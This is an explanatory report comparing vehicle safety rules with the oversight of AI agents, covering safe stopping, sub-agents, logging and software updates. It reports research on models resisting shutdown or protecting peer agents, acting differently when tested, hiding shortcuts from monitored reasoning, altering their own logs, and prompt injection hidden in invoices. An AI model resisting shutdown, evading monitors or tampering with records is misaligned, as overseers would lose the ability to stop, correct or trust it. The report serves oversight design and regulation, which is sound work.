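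Waymo said its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that its cars handled 7,000 of them successfully on the day of the power cut, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But the cars occasionally requested confirmation of their choice from a remote employee. Waymo said the power cut caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed the answers. The company promised a software update to handle power cuts better.

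Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes an employee 30 seconds. Seven employees can keep up, but if a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, the company needs 80. A reasonable precaution for one car then fails for the fleet because all the cars depend on the same few people.

Human drivers also get stuck at dark junctions, but each can decide to edge forward without asking anyone. Cars that run the same software tend to stop together. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also took down mobile networks, which could have cut the stopped cars off from help. It adds that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire. A Teamsters official quoted in Fortune (2025) raised a similar concern about emergency crews. The concern is reasonable, though the union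 opposes driverless trucks and has an interest in raising it.

An approval authority that tests one vehicle would not find this problem, because one Waymo car that stops at a dark junction, switches on its hazard lights and waits a minute for confirmation has done little wrong. The European Commission's requirements for the stopped state concern a single vehicle and set no limit on how many may stop together. To cover the fleet, an authority would have to ask the operator how many cars could need help at once, and whether those cars can manage without it.

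### Stopping halfway through a batch of payments

*Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines the stopped state as one that reduces the risk of "a collision or other loss", and adds that its form depends heavily on the operational design domain. But a road vehicle nearly always ends up stationary with the brake on. An AI agent has no single equivalent, because the safe place to stop depends on what it was doing.

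One Tuesday, the building firm's invoice agent from the earlier sections is working through 20 invoices worth €8,600. For each one, the gateway between the model and its tools places a payment in the bank's overnight queue, and the accounting software then marks the invoice as paid. The agent stops during the twelfth invoice. The bank has accepted the €740 payment, but the accounts still show the invoice as unpaid. The eleven earlier payments, worth €4,900, are waiting in the queue, and the agent has not started the last eight invoices.

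| Response | What happens to the batch | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Everything stays as it is, and the bank sends twelve payments in the morning | The next run sees the twelfth invoice as unpaid and pays it again |
| Reverse | The gateway cancels payments that are still in the queue | Suppliers who were owed the money do not get it |
| Finish to a safe point | The software marks the twelfth invoice as paid and starts no more | The system keeps acting when its information may be wrong |
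| Hand over | A clerk receives a list of what is done, half done and not started | Nobody reads the list before the bank sends the money |

Freezing resembles the straight stop of a car, and it is the easiest to build. But it stops only the agent, so payments already in the queue still go out the next morning. The firm wants this if the agent stopped because it had reached its daily limit, but would probably want to hold the queue as well if the agent stopped because a supplier had deceived it. A rule that only requires an agent to have a stop button doesn't specify when the queue should be held too.

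Database engineers solved a version of the problem decades ago with the transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. When a bank moves money between two of its own accounts, the database records the planned changes in a log. If the power fails after the database has debited one account but before it has credited the other, it uses the log to undo the half-finished transfer when it restarts.

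The building firm cannot rely on this alone, because its accounts and the bank's queue are separate systems, and neither can undo changes in the other. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes a way to handle long jobs made up of many smaller transactions. Each step Tᵢ has a compensating step Cᵢ that cancels its effect, except the last, which needs none because the job is complete once it finishes. If the job fails after step j, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order, from Cⱼ to C₁. The job therefore ends with either all its steps done or every completed step compensated.

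For each invoice, T₁ puts the payment in the queue, T₂ marks the invoice as paid, and C₁ removes the payment from the queue. Since processing of the twelfth invoice stopped between T₁ and T₂, the gateway can either run C₁ or go on to T₂. Either way, the accounts will match the bank. The gateway should complete or reverse each invoice separately, because one supplier's bill has nothing to do with another's. There is little reason to cancel the first eleven payments unless something was wrong with them.

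Compensating for a step does not always undo it. Until the next working morning, C₁ removes the payment without trace. After that, the only compensating step is to ask the supplier for a refund, which the supplier may refuse. A compensating step can also fail halfway, so engineers design it to be safe to repeat. They make payments safe to repeat by giving each one a unique reference, so that the bank recognises and ignores a second request for the same invoice. Using these references would remove the main danger of freezing.

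Continuing to a safe point before stopping is the equivalent of pulling over, and the Cruise crash shows that this can be dangerous when a system has misunderstood its situation. A model in that state should not be responsible for bringing the task to a safe point. The gateway can do this instead, by following a fixed procedure and using its own log of what the bank has accepted. The procedure does not use the contents of invoices, so a misleading invoice cannot change what the gateway does.

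The right response therefore depends on the reason for the stop. At the daily limit, the gateway can finish the current invoice and pass the rest to a clerk. If the purchase-order database has returned last month's records, every payment since the fault began may be wrong and should stay in the queue until someone has checked it. A confirmed wrong payment, the closest equivalent to a collision, calls for the same response. When a user presses stop without giving a reason, the cautious response is to start nothing new and hold every payment that can still be held.

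A regulator could require the deployer to declare a stopped state for each of these triggers, much as carmakers declare which failures make a car stop at once. For this agent, the core requirement is that after any stop, each invoice must be either both paid and recorded or neither, and a restart must not pay any invoice twice.

Checking that the agent stops safely is easier than testing a shuttle, which nobody can stop at every metre of every street in its district. If each of the 20 invoices involves five steps, the agent could stop at 100 points. An examiner can write a script that interrupts a test copy at each point, restarts it and compares the bank's queue with the accounts. The examiner should also cut the connection to the bank just after it accepts a payment and before its reply arrives, because the gateway then has no record of whether the bank accepted the payment.

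### Actions that cannot be undone

Suppose a user asks a general-purpose agent to switch home insurance. The agent cancels the old policy, and the user presses stop before it buys the new one. If the agent freezes, the house stays uninsured. The agent can undo the cancellation only if the old insurer will reinstate the policy, and finishing the switch means buying something after the user has said to stop.

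The agent could have avoided this by buying the new policy first. Both policies might then overlap for a day, which costs a few euros. Engineers who design long transactions likewise put the steps they can compensate for first and the irreversible one, sometimes called the pivot, as late as possible. Only steps that the system can safely repeat until they succeed should come after the pivot. An agent moving a company's files to a new server should copy all of them, check the copies and only then delete the originals. It can stop at any moment before the deletion without losing anything.

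Some tasks have no such order. If an agent has threatened a landlord by email, a second email withdrawing the threat does not restore the earlier relationship. The deployer can at least delay every email for a few minutes, as some email services already do, so that the user has time to press stop.

For a general-purpose agent such as OpenAI's Dots, a regulator cannot list the safe stopping points in advance. It can still require some things after every stop, whatever the task:

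- the agent starts no new action
- the service holds any pending action that it can still hold
- the user gets a list of what the agent has done, including anything half finished

An examiner could test all three on a sample of tasks. In the insurance example, they let the user find out quickly that the house is uninsured, but they do not make the resulting state safe.

Stanford's distinction between attainable and expected conditions is useful for agents here. A deployer might say that its agent stopped as safely as it could, given that it had already cancelled the policy. An examiner should ask what state a competent assistant with the same tools would have left behind by working in a sensible order from the start.

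### Agents that start other agents

Unlike a vehicle's wheels, an agent's sub-agents may keep running after the agent stops. For example, an agent comparing 30 suppliers' prices might start 30 sub-agents, each with its own copy of the model and permission to send enquiries. If the user stops the main agent, the sub-agents may keep sending emails with nothing left to collect the answers. The agent may also have scheduled a job that runs again at midnight.

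Ordinary computing techniques can cut off sub-agents when the main agent stops. Each sub-agent can receive a credential derived from the main agent's, so that revoking the main agent's credential revokes them all. The service can also make each credential expire after a minute unless the main agent renews it, so sub-agents lose access even if the stop command never reaches them. If 30 sub-agents each send an email every ten seconds, a one-minute expiry still allows up to 180 emails after the main agent stops. For payments, the expiry period would have to be much shorter, or the gateway would have to check each request with the main service.

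These measures need something outside the agents to keep a register of which agents are running and who started them. An examiner can then give the main agent a job to divide among other agents, stop the main agent at random moments, and count the requests that arrive afterwards. The test cannot cover another company's agent that has accepted work from this one. To stop that agent, the service would have to send a cancellation and depend on the other company to honour it.

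### Whether a model accepts being stopped

In experiments, some AI models have sometimes tried to keep running when someone switched them off, which a car's software does not do. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models simple tasks and warned them that they would be shut down before they could finish. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when their instructions told them to allow it. The rate varied greatly with the model and the wording, and reached 97% in the worst case.

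Researchers disagree about what this means. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, repeated the experiment with instructions that clearly put the shutdown above the task, and the models they tested then complied. This suggests that those models, at least, had been trying to finish the task more than to survive. Schlatter and colleagues found that clearer instructions helped but did not stop the interference in every model they tried. For an authority, how often an agent blocks a stop command matters more than why, since an agent that blocks the command and keeps making payments is dangerous whatever its motive.

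In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter, Crispino and colleagues reported that models sometimes also acted to prevent the shutdown of another AI agent without being asked. The situations were artificial, but the finding is a reason not to rely on a main agent to stop its own sub-agents.

Good behaviour in such tests is also weak evidence, because a threat of shutdown was one of the things that made Anthropic's Mythos Preview especially likely to recognise that it was being tested.

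Companies can still train models to accept being stopped, and Microsoft intends to. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the company had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

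The ranking directly addresses the eagerness to finish that the 2025 experiments seem to show, but not the half-finished work an agent can leave behind. A model could accept shutdown instantly and still leave the twelfth invoice paid at the bank but recorded as unpaid in the accounts.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to the vehicle rules. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the people overseeing them must be able to halt them "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include paying a firm's invoices. The article also does not define a safe state, but standards writers could, for example by requiring a declared stopped state for each trigger.

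Neither text makes it safe to rely on the model to comply with a shutdown. For the invoice agent, the stop should work through the gateway and the bank's credential, which the model cannot alter. If the gateway refuses every request, the stop works whether or not the model complies. A coding agent with broad access to the computer it runs on is harder to contain, because it may be able to reach the program that is supposed to stop it. The deployer has to run that program on a separate machine, under an account for which the agent has no password.

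### Whether anyone is ready to take over

The UN's 2026 rules distinguish driving features that need a fallback user from those that do not. If a feature needs one, the system must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. Both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe location when they leave their domain, according to SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), which corrects a draft that suggested an easier standard for features without a fallback user.

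Deployers of AI agents often name a person who will step in, but few rules require them to check that the person is available. If the invoice agent stops at 17:30 on a Friday and sends the clerk a message, the clerk may not read it until nine on Monday, an hour after the bank releases the queued payments. The handover fails much as a takeover request to a sleeping driver does, even though the clerk had the whole weekend to respond.

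Regulation 157 suggests two remedies. The agent could run only while somebody is available, which the gateway could check by asking the clerk to confirm each morning and again after lunch. There should also be a default for when nobody answers. The payment queue could hold its payments until someone releases them, much as a car stops when its driver doesn't respond. Suppliers may then wait days for their money, but the firm can still pay them late, and it cannot easily recover money from a fraudster.

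The time limit has to suit the work. Ten seconds may be enough to grasp a traffic situation, but a clerk who takes over eleven queued payments and one ambiguous one needs perhaps 20 minutes and a clear list. Someone taking over programming that an agent has worked on for a week may need a day. An examiner could test this fairly easily by stopping the agent partway through a job, giving the list to several clerks who have not seen the job before, and counting how many find the ambiguous payment.

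As with Waymo's cars, a handover that works for one firm may not work for all of them at once. Suppose 5,000 firms use the same invoice service and a faulty update stops every copy at ten in the morning. If each firm needs 20 minutes of help from the accounting-software company's 50 support staff, the last firm will wait more than 33 working hours. Most firms will finish before lunch if their own clerks can deal with the list. A deployer applying for approval should have to show who would take over if every copy stopped at once, and that those people could do so without calling the same support desk.

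An authority's order to stop an unsafe service would cause the same rush. Unless the danger is immediate, the authority could let each copy finish its current invoice and shut the copies down in groups over a day or two. If it is immediate, the banks can suspend the agents' payment credentials within minutes, even at firms that ignore the order. Agents that only write files or send email don't go through a bank, so the authority would depend on the deployer, or the developer that supplies the model, to cut them off.

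## Recording what happened

After an automated vehicle crashes or stops, investigators use two kinds of recorder to find out what it did and whether a person or the driving system was in control. The event data recorder (EDR) saves vehicle data from the seconds around a crash. The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) logs when the driving system was active and which significant events occurred, whether or not the vehicle crashed.

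### The crash recorder

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) covers event data recorders (EDRs) in cars and vans. Twice a second for the five seconds before a crash, the recorder stores the speed, steering angle, accelerator position and whether the brake was on. It then measures the change in speed 100 times a second for up to a quarter of a second. It must have room for at least three crashes, and it must be impossible to switch off. If an airbag fires, the recorder locks that crash's data so that a later bump cannot overwrite it.

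Recording starts if the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, if an airbag or similar restraint fires, or if a device such as a pop-up bonnet deploys to protect a pedestrian. A car without such a device can hit a pedestrian and record nothing. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 40 km/h hits a 75 kg person, the impact slows the car by about 2 km/h (40 × 75/1,575). Emergency braking could slow it by another 5 km/h in the same 150 milliseconds, and the total would still be below the threshold. Chen and Hynd (2025), who advised the UK's transport department on what a driving recorder should store, also point out in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that a conventional EDR may miss collisions with pedestrians and cyclists.

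The EDR also doesn't record sound, video, location, date, time or anything about the driver. It stores the status of driver aids such as cruise control, but the UN's list has no entry for an automated driving system. An investigator could therefore learn the car's speed but not whether a person was driving it.

### The driving recorder

The European Commission's 2022 regulation lists 17 occurrences, in six groups, that a fully automated vehicle must log while its driving system is active.

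| Group | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| Switching on and off | Activation; deactivation |
| Remote operator | Request to the operator; input from the operator |
| Emergencies | Start and end of emergency operation; start of a minimal risk manoeuvre; arrival in the stopped state |
| Collisions | Detected collision; signal that triggers the EDR |
| Failures | Failure of the driving system; failure elsewhere in the vehicle |
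| Lane changes | Start, end and abandonment of a lane change; start and end of an intentional lane crossing |

Routine lane changes would soon fill the recorder's memory, so it is only required to keep them if they happen within 30 seconds before an emergency, a collision, an EDR signal or an abandoned lane change. It always keeps abandoned lane changes.

For each occurrence, the recorder stores the date, the time to within one second, the GPS position and, where appropriate, the reason. An investigator must also be able to identify the software that was running. If several entries share a timestamp, the record must show their order.

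The Commission recommends room for 2,500 timestamps, to cover six months of use. That is about 14 a day, which is plenty for a shuttle that starts each morning, stops each evening and rarely needs help. A shuttle that sends its remote operator 20 requests a day and gets 20 answers would fill the memory in two months. The recorder then overwrites the oldest entries first, subject to any legal rules on how long data must remain available. If each entry takes 100 bytes, all 2,500 fit in less space than a typical phone photo, so the recommendation is modest given the price of memory.

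In cars and vans, the data must survive the impacts used in the UN's frontal and side crash tests. For buses and lorries, the manufacturer may instead shock-test the storage device and mount it where the vehicle's structure protects it. Investigators must be able to read the data through the standard diagnostic port, even if the main power supply has failed.

The rule on tampering is much vaguer. It requires "adequate protection" against manipulation such as erasing data, and gives an anti-tampering design as an example. Two competent engineers could easily disagree about whether a recorder complies. The European Commission's 2026 amendment did not change the recorder rules.

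The Commission also limits what a crash record reveals about people. Anyone who downloads the EDR data can also download the driving recorder's entries for at least the 30 seconds before the crash. This copy leaves out the date, the time and anything that identifies the vehicle, its user or its owner. Each entry instead gives the interval before the crash signal, such as "four seconds before". If those 30 seconds contain no entries, the copy includes the last activation and deactivation since the vehicle was switched on. A researcher can then tell whether the system was driving without learning whose car it was.

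### What vehicle records settle

A record of who was in control can decide who has to pay. Chen and Hynd explain that in Great Britain, if the record shows that the system was driving, the company authorised to answer for it is liable rather than the person on board. The record can also show whether the vehicle followed its own procedures, for example whether it began to stop as soon as a sensor failed.

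Such a log is less useful for explaining a mistake. In the Cruise crash described earlier, it would have shown a collision followed by a manoeuvre to pull over, perhaps with "side impact" as the reason. An investigator would have learned how the software had classified the collision, but not that a woman was under the car. The log would also have no entry for a shuttle passing a cyclist with ten centimetres to spare, unless the system treated the situation as an emergency.

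The UN's 2026 rules address part of this problem. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the recorder must log events and also save continuous data around a trigger such as a collision, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information. The data must include images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. The UN's recorder group had agreed to make the images mandatory, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of an April 2026 correction. The UN working party adopted the change in May, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists the new recording specifications among the changes in the final June text. The parallel Global Technical Regulation has the same 14-second window.

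Images from the seven seconds before the Cruise impact would probably have shown the other car throwing the woman into the taxi's path. They would also have shown the faces of anyone crossing the street. The UN had kept video out of the older crash recorder, so recording images shifts the priority from protecting privacy towards explaining crashes.

Images are useful only if the recorder starts at the right time. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), associations of vehicle and parts manufacturers object that several triggers borrowed from the rules for heavy vehicles don't reliably indicate a crash. They call the sudden-deceleration trigger too sensitive for a recorder that must store time-series data over several months. Every false trigger uses up memory and may eventually displace the record of a real crash.

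The manufacturer may store the data on or off the vehicle. Either way, investigators must be able to retrieve it through an interface that follows a published standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the guidance. The draft global text also requires manufacturers to provide the information needed to interpret the data, as Sidley notes. Without that information, an authority could have a complete copy of the data and not know what "fault 0x3F" means.

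### A log for the invoice agent

For the building firm's invoice agent, the gateway is the obvious recorder, because every request passes through it. The gateway should log:

- each activation and stop, with the reason
- each tool call, with its inputs and result
- each approval sought or given, with what the approver saw
- each change to the agent's permissions, and who made it
- each sub-agent started, with its task and permissions
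- the versions of the model, the instructions and the gateway

Suppose a supplier bills a €1,400 delivery of bricks twice, under different invoice numbers. The firm paid the first bill, number 2291, nine days ago. The log for the second, with entries for other invoices left out, might look like this:

| Time | Entry | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00:02 | Activation | Agent 4.2, model of 3 November, gateway 1.9 |
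| 09:31:40 | Permission change | Administrator A cuts the payment history open to the agent from twelve months to seven days |
| 10:14:07 | Tool call | Reads invoice 2304: €1,400, purchase order 5518 |
| 10:14:09 | Tool call | Looks up order 5518: €1,400, still open |
| 10:14:11 | Sub-agent started | Task: find earlier payments for order 5518. Permission: read payment history |
| 10:14:13 | Tool call by sub-agent | Searches payment history for order 5518: no result |
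| 10:14:15 | Approval sought | Clerk B sees the supplier, the amount and "no earlier payment found" |
| 10:14:18 | Approval given | Clerk B |
| 10:14:19 | Tool call | Queues €1,400 to the supplier's registered account, and the bank accepts |
| 18:00:00 | Stop | End of working hours |

An investigator could conclude from this that the agent looked for an earlier payment but could not have found one, because an administrator had removed its access to the first payment less than an hour before. The clerk approved the bill in three seconds, relying on a statement that was true only of the last seven days. The payment stayed within every limit. If the agent has to catch a double bill only when it has enough information, it did not fail here, and the fault lies with the administrator or with the accounting-software company, which let the gateway show the clerk "no earlier payment found" without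 mentioning the seven days.

Without the permission entry, the same log would make the agent look careless. Regulators could choose which entries to require by testing whether leaving one out hides the cause of a mistake. For the driving recorder, Chen and Hynd listed the data a vehicle could supply, had collision investigators separate essential data from data that would merely be useful, and used invented incidents to explain why each item was needed. A regulator could write up 50 wrong payments, delete one kind of log entry at a time and see whether accountants still find the cause.

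The log does not show whether the agent would have caught the duplicate with twelve months of history, but an examiner can find out by restoring that history in a test copy and running the same invoice 20 times. Investigators cannot recreate a car crash as accurately. However, the test requires the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn by then.

The UN's 14-second window would not work for this agent. A car usually detects a crash at once, so its recorder can select which images to keep. But a double payment looks like any other payment until somebody compares the accounts, perhaps months later. The gateway therefore has to keep the full detail of every payment, including the invoice itself and what the clerk saw.

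At 20 invoices a day and seven entries per invoice, the log grows by nearly 20,000 entries in six months. That is about eight times the Commission's figure for vehicles, but an office computer can easily store it. The deployer should not overwrite the log after six months, because an annual audit may be what reveals the error. It should keep the log at least until the auditors have finished with that year's accounts.

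An examiner can check the recorder before release by sending the gateway a thousand known requests, including some it should refuse, and comparing the log with the requests sent. Cutting the power halfway through would test whether the log survives.

A similar recorder would work for a general-purpose agent such as OpenAI's Dots, because the service can log a tool call whatever the user's goal is. Broad tools such as web browsers are harder to record usefully. If the agent clicks on a certain point of a page, an investigator can't interpret the log entry unless the recorder also saved the page. A general-purpose agent therefore needs something like the UN's images for almost everything it does.

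### The AI Act and technical standards

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and supervise its operation. The Act does not list the events to record, except for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must include at least the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This list is the Act's closest equivalent to the Commission's 17 occurrences.

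Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 12 does not mention tampering or a common format.

None of this would apply to the invoice agent, whose work is not high-risk under the Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists a very similar agent among common uses. It reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders, sends them for approval and triggers payment. According to the paper, data protection law applies to this agent, but the high-risk rules apply only if it also judges whether people are creditworthy.

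Even for high-risk systems, the Act leaves the detail to technical standards, which are late. Nannini and colleagues describe two drafts: prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN ISO/IEC 24970, which covers only logging. In early 2026, prEN 18229-1 was still a confidential working draft that had not gone out for public comment, and the standards bodies aimed to finish the delayed work in the last quarter of the year. Neither the Act nor the drafts use "agent" as a legal category, so a developer can't simply look up what an agent's log should contain.

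In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of incidents into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as a prompt injection; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request. They argue that investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools to tell which factors contributed. They recommend that developers and deployers keep this material and provide it to investigators on request. Existing incident reports rely mostly on public information, which excludes sensitive material such as the agent's reasoning or browsing history.

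In the brick example, the shortened payment history is a contextual factor. If the test copy also paid the second bill when it had the full history, the investigator would suspect a cognitive factor, such as treating a new invoice number as proof of a new delivery. If the copy started paying such bills only after a model update, a system factor would be more likely. The sample log can establish only the contextual factor. Establishing the other two requires access to the model, which supports the paper's view that activity logs are not enough.

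### Written reasoning as a record

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. The invoice agent might have written, "No earlier payment for order 5518, so this is a new bill." An investigator would want to read that. The closest thing in a vehicle's records is the brief "reason for the occurrence". But a model's account of its reasoning can be incomplete or wrong, and training can make the account worse.

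*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An investigator who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest in its work while it was learning to leave things out. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

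OpenAI researchers had earlier produced a similar effect on purpose. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed that it meant to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating but hid its intention. It could avoid the penalty by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning as well as by not cheating. The researchers advise developers not to put strong training pressure on written reasoning.

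Regulators could accidentally cause the same problem if they fined companies for what they read in models' reasoning, because developers would then have a motive to train their models to leave out embarrassing passages. A safer rule would make companies liable for what their agents do, require them to keep the reasoning for investigators, and require developers to disclose any training that rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning. An authority would have to check that disclosure by auditing training records, because the reasoning may show no sign of such training.

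It could also measure how much the agent leaves out of its reasoning. An examiner gives the agent several hundred tasks that offer a shortcut, uses the gateway's log to count the shortcuts the agent takes, and then counts how many of those appear in its reasoning. If 95 out of 100 appear, the reasoning is a useful lead in an investigation. If only 60 do, the fact that the reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut is very little evidence that the agent didn't take one. The examiner should include some tasks that do not look like tests, for the reasons given earlier.

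The examiner can also use the test copy to check the reason an agent gave for a particular action. If the agent said it paid because it found no earlier payment, the examiner can rerun the case with an earlier payment for the copy to find. If the copy still pays, the stated reason was false, or at least incomplete.

### Private data and records held by several companies

The Commission can strip names and dates from a crash record because engineers can study braking without them, but an accountant investigating a wrong payment has to know who received the money. The log also records how the firm's own staff work, including that Clerk B approves bills in three seconds, and an employer might use this for something other than safety.

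The firm can reduce the exposure by keeping one copy with the names for itself and a second copy for an authority or researcher. The second copy replaces each supplier and clerk with a code and each date with an interval, as in the vehicle rules. The codes have to depend on a secret key. If the gateway made them from account numbers with a publicly known formula, anyone with a list of suppliers' accounts could run the formula on each one and match the results.

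General-purpose agents make this much harder. A week of one person's use of Dots might include a medical appointment, a quarrel with a landlord and the text of other people's emails. A recorder that saved every page and message would create a detailed record of the user's private life, which would attract thieves. The service could encrypt the contents with a key held by the user and leave only the kind, time and result of each action readable. An authority could then see that the agent sent 400 emails in an hour, but would need the user's consent or a court order to read them. A user suspected of misusing the agent is unlikely to consent and may destroy the key.

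A vehicle's manufacturer is responsible for its recorder, even if a supplier made it, but the evidence about the invoice agent is spread across at least four organisations. The model's developer knows exactly which version ran and may have the model's full reasoning, since developers often show customers only a summary. The accounting-software company has the gateway's log. The building firm has the purchase orders and knows why the administrator changed the permissions. The bank knows what it paid. According to Nannini and colleagues, EU law treats a general-purpose model and the agent built on it as separate objects, and their providers may have different obligations.

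Investigators can join these records only if the records share a reference. The unique number that stops the bank from paying an invoice twice would work if each company stored it with its own entries. Each entry also needs a sequence number, because several sub-agents may make dozens of calls within a second, and timestamps accurate to one second can't show their order. An approval could make the deployer responsible for assembling the whole record within, say, five working days. Before granting approval, the authority could pick 20 test payments at random and ask for the full record of each, which would quickly reveal any gaps in the contracts between the companies.

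### Agents with access to their own logs

A car's driving software has no reason to look for its recorder, but an AI agent with broad access to a computer may come across its log while working with other files. It might delete the log to free up disk space, or alter it to hide a shortcut. The invoice agent can't do either as long as only the gateway can write to the log. For a coding agent, the deployer should send each entry immediately to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

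The people who run the service may also want to change the record, as Cruise's omission of the dragging from its first reports suggests. A chain of fingerprints makes this detectable. A fingerprint here is a short code that a standard formula, called a hash function, computes from a piece of data. For entry eᵢ the gateway computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

where H is the hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the entry before. If someone later changes "seven days" to "twelve months" in the permission entry, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. A company could still recompute the whole chain, so the gateway should send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as the bank, every hour. Anything altered after that will no longer match. This gives a regulator a much clearer test than "adequate protection", since an examiner can change one character in a copy of the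 log and see whether the check fails.

The chain can't show that an entry is missing if the gateway never wrote it. For payments, comparing the log with the bank's own list can reveal missing entries, because every payment on that list should have a matching entry in the log. For an agent that only edits files or sends messages, there is no independent record to compare against unless the file store or email provider keeps one.

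Some agents need to read their history. The invoice agent has to see earlier payments to avoid repeating them, and a read-only copy of the payment list is enough for that. It does not need to see which entries set off the monitoring system's alarm, and if it could study those, it might learn which actions the system misses.

Finally, the log can mislead whoever reads it, because it contains text from outside the firm, including any instructions that a dishonest supplier hid in an invoice. People will rarely read 20,000 entries themselves. They will probably use another AI model, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it searched its test records for cheating. Hidden instructions could then mislead that model as well as the agent, for example by telling it to report no problems. The investigating model should therefore have no tools beyond searching the log, and a person should check a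 random sample of the entries it passed as harmless.

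## Changing an approved system

The invoice agent's log starts with the versions of the agent, the model and the gateway, because investigators need to know what was running. An approval authority needs to know this too. Its approval covers the design it examined, but a manufacturer can now change overnight how every vehicle it has sold behaves. UN Regulation 156 sets out how manufacturers can make such changes and keep their approvals.

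### One update under Regulation 156

Suppose a shuttle company finds that its vehicles brake rather late for people standing near the kerb. It writes version 3.2 of the driving software, which slows the shuttle earlier. The same update changes the colours on the passenger screen.

To get approval under Regulation 156, the company must hold a certificate for its software update management system, the audited process it uses to decide on, document and deliver software changes. Under the UN (2021) text, the certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority may check at any time that the company still follows the process. If the certificate expires, existing vehicle approvals remain valid. The EU is stricter about the safety management certificate, and a company can lose its existing approvals if that certificate expires.

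The company first works out which other systems depend on the software it is changing. It then lists the shuttles that should get version 3.2 and checks the update against each shuttle's last known hardware and software. A shuttle with a replacement camera, for instance, might need a different version.

Next, the company has to decide whether the update affects anything that an authority approved. It considers whether entries in the approval file need to change, whether the old test results still cover the updated vehicle, and whether any change to the vehicle's functions affects the approval. The new screen colours clearly don't affect anything approved. Earlier braking changes how the shuttle performs in the pedestrian tests, so the old results no longer cover it and the company must notify the authority. As with other changes to an approved design, the authority may accept the update,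 extend the approval after new tests, or require a new approval.

The company first decides for itself whether an update changes anything important. If it wrongly decides that version 3.2 does not, the authority may not find out until it audits the company. The company must therefore record each update's purpose, which systems the update may affect, which of those are approved, whether the company asked for approval, and that the update passed its tests. An auditor can then pick ten updates that the company considered harmless and check its reasoning.

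The software identification number, or RXSWIN, links the software on a vehicle to its approval. The X stands for the number of a regulation, so one vehicle can have an identifier for its brakes and another for its steering. An identifier changes only when an update leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval. The company keeps a register of the software versions each identifier covers, with a checksum or similar fingerprint for every version. An inspector can read the identifier through the diagnostic port and look up what should be installed.

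The European Commission created its own identifier for fully automated vehicles, the R2022/1426SWIN. If the vehicle does not store it, the manufacturer must declare which software versions belong to which approval. The manufacturer may also obtain a separate approval to distinguish software for vehicles already on the road from software for new ones, for example when newer shuttles have better cameras.

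The Commission also requires manufacturers to document any continuous learning, in which a system keeps adjusting itself in use. An identifier is of little help with such a system, because two shuttles with the same number could come to drive differently.

Regulation 156 also covers how updates are installed. The shuttle must have enough power to finish the update and to recover if it fails. If driving during installation might be unsafe, the company must prevent anyone from driving the shuttle. After a failed or interrupted update, the shuttle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. If someone has to recalibrate a sensor, the update may proceed only with a skilled person present or in control.

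The company must be able to tell the user beforehand what the update is for, what it changes, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether it succeeded. An agent's users need this information too. For example, a clerk who has learned that the invoice agent always queries credit notes should know if the new version no longer does.

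### Gaps in the update rules

The EU is phasing in these rules. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, they have applied to some new vehicle types since July 2022 and will reach the last group, vehicles completed by a second manufacturer, in July 2029.

Regulators are still correcting the system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany reported problems with assessment and enforcement in a case where one authority had issued a company's certificate and another had approved its vehicle. Germany proposed that the same authority do both. The United Kingdom replied that this would seriously affect companies that use several authorities, because a certificate covers a manufacturer's whole organisation. The same dispute could easily arise over agents if one authority audited the model's developer and another approved the deployer's service.

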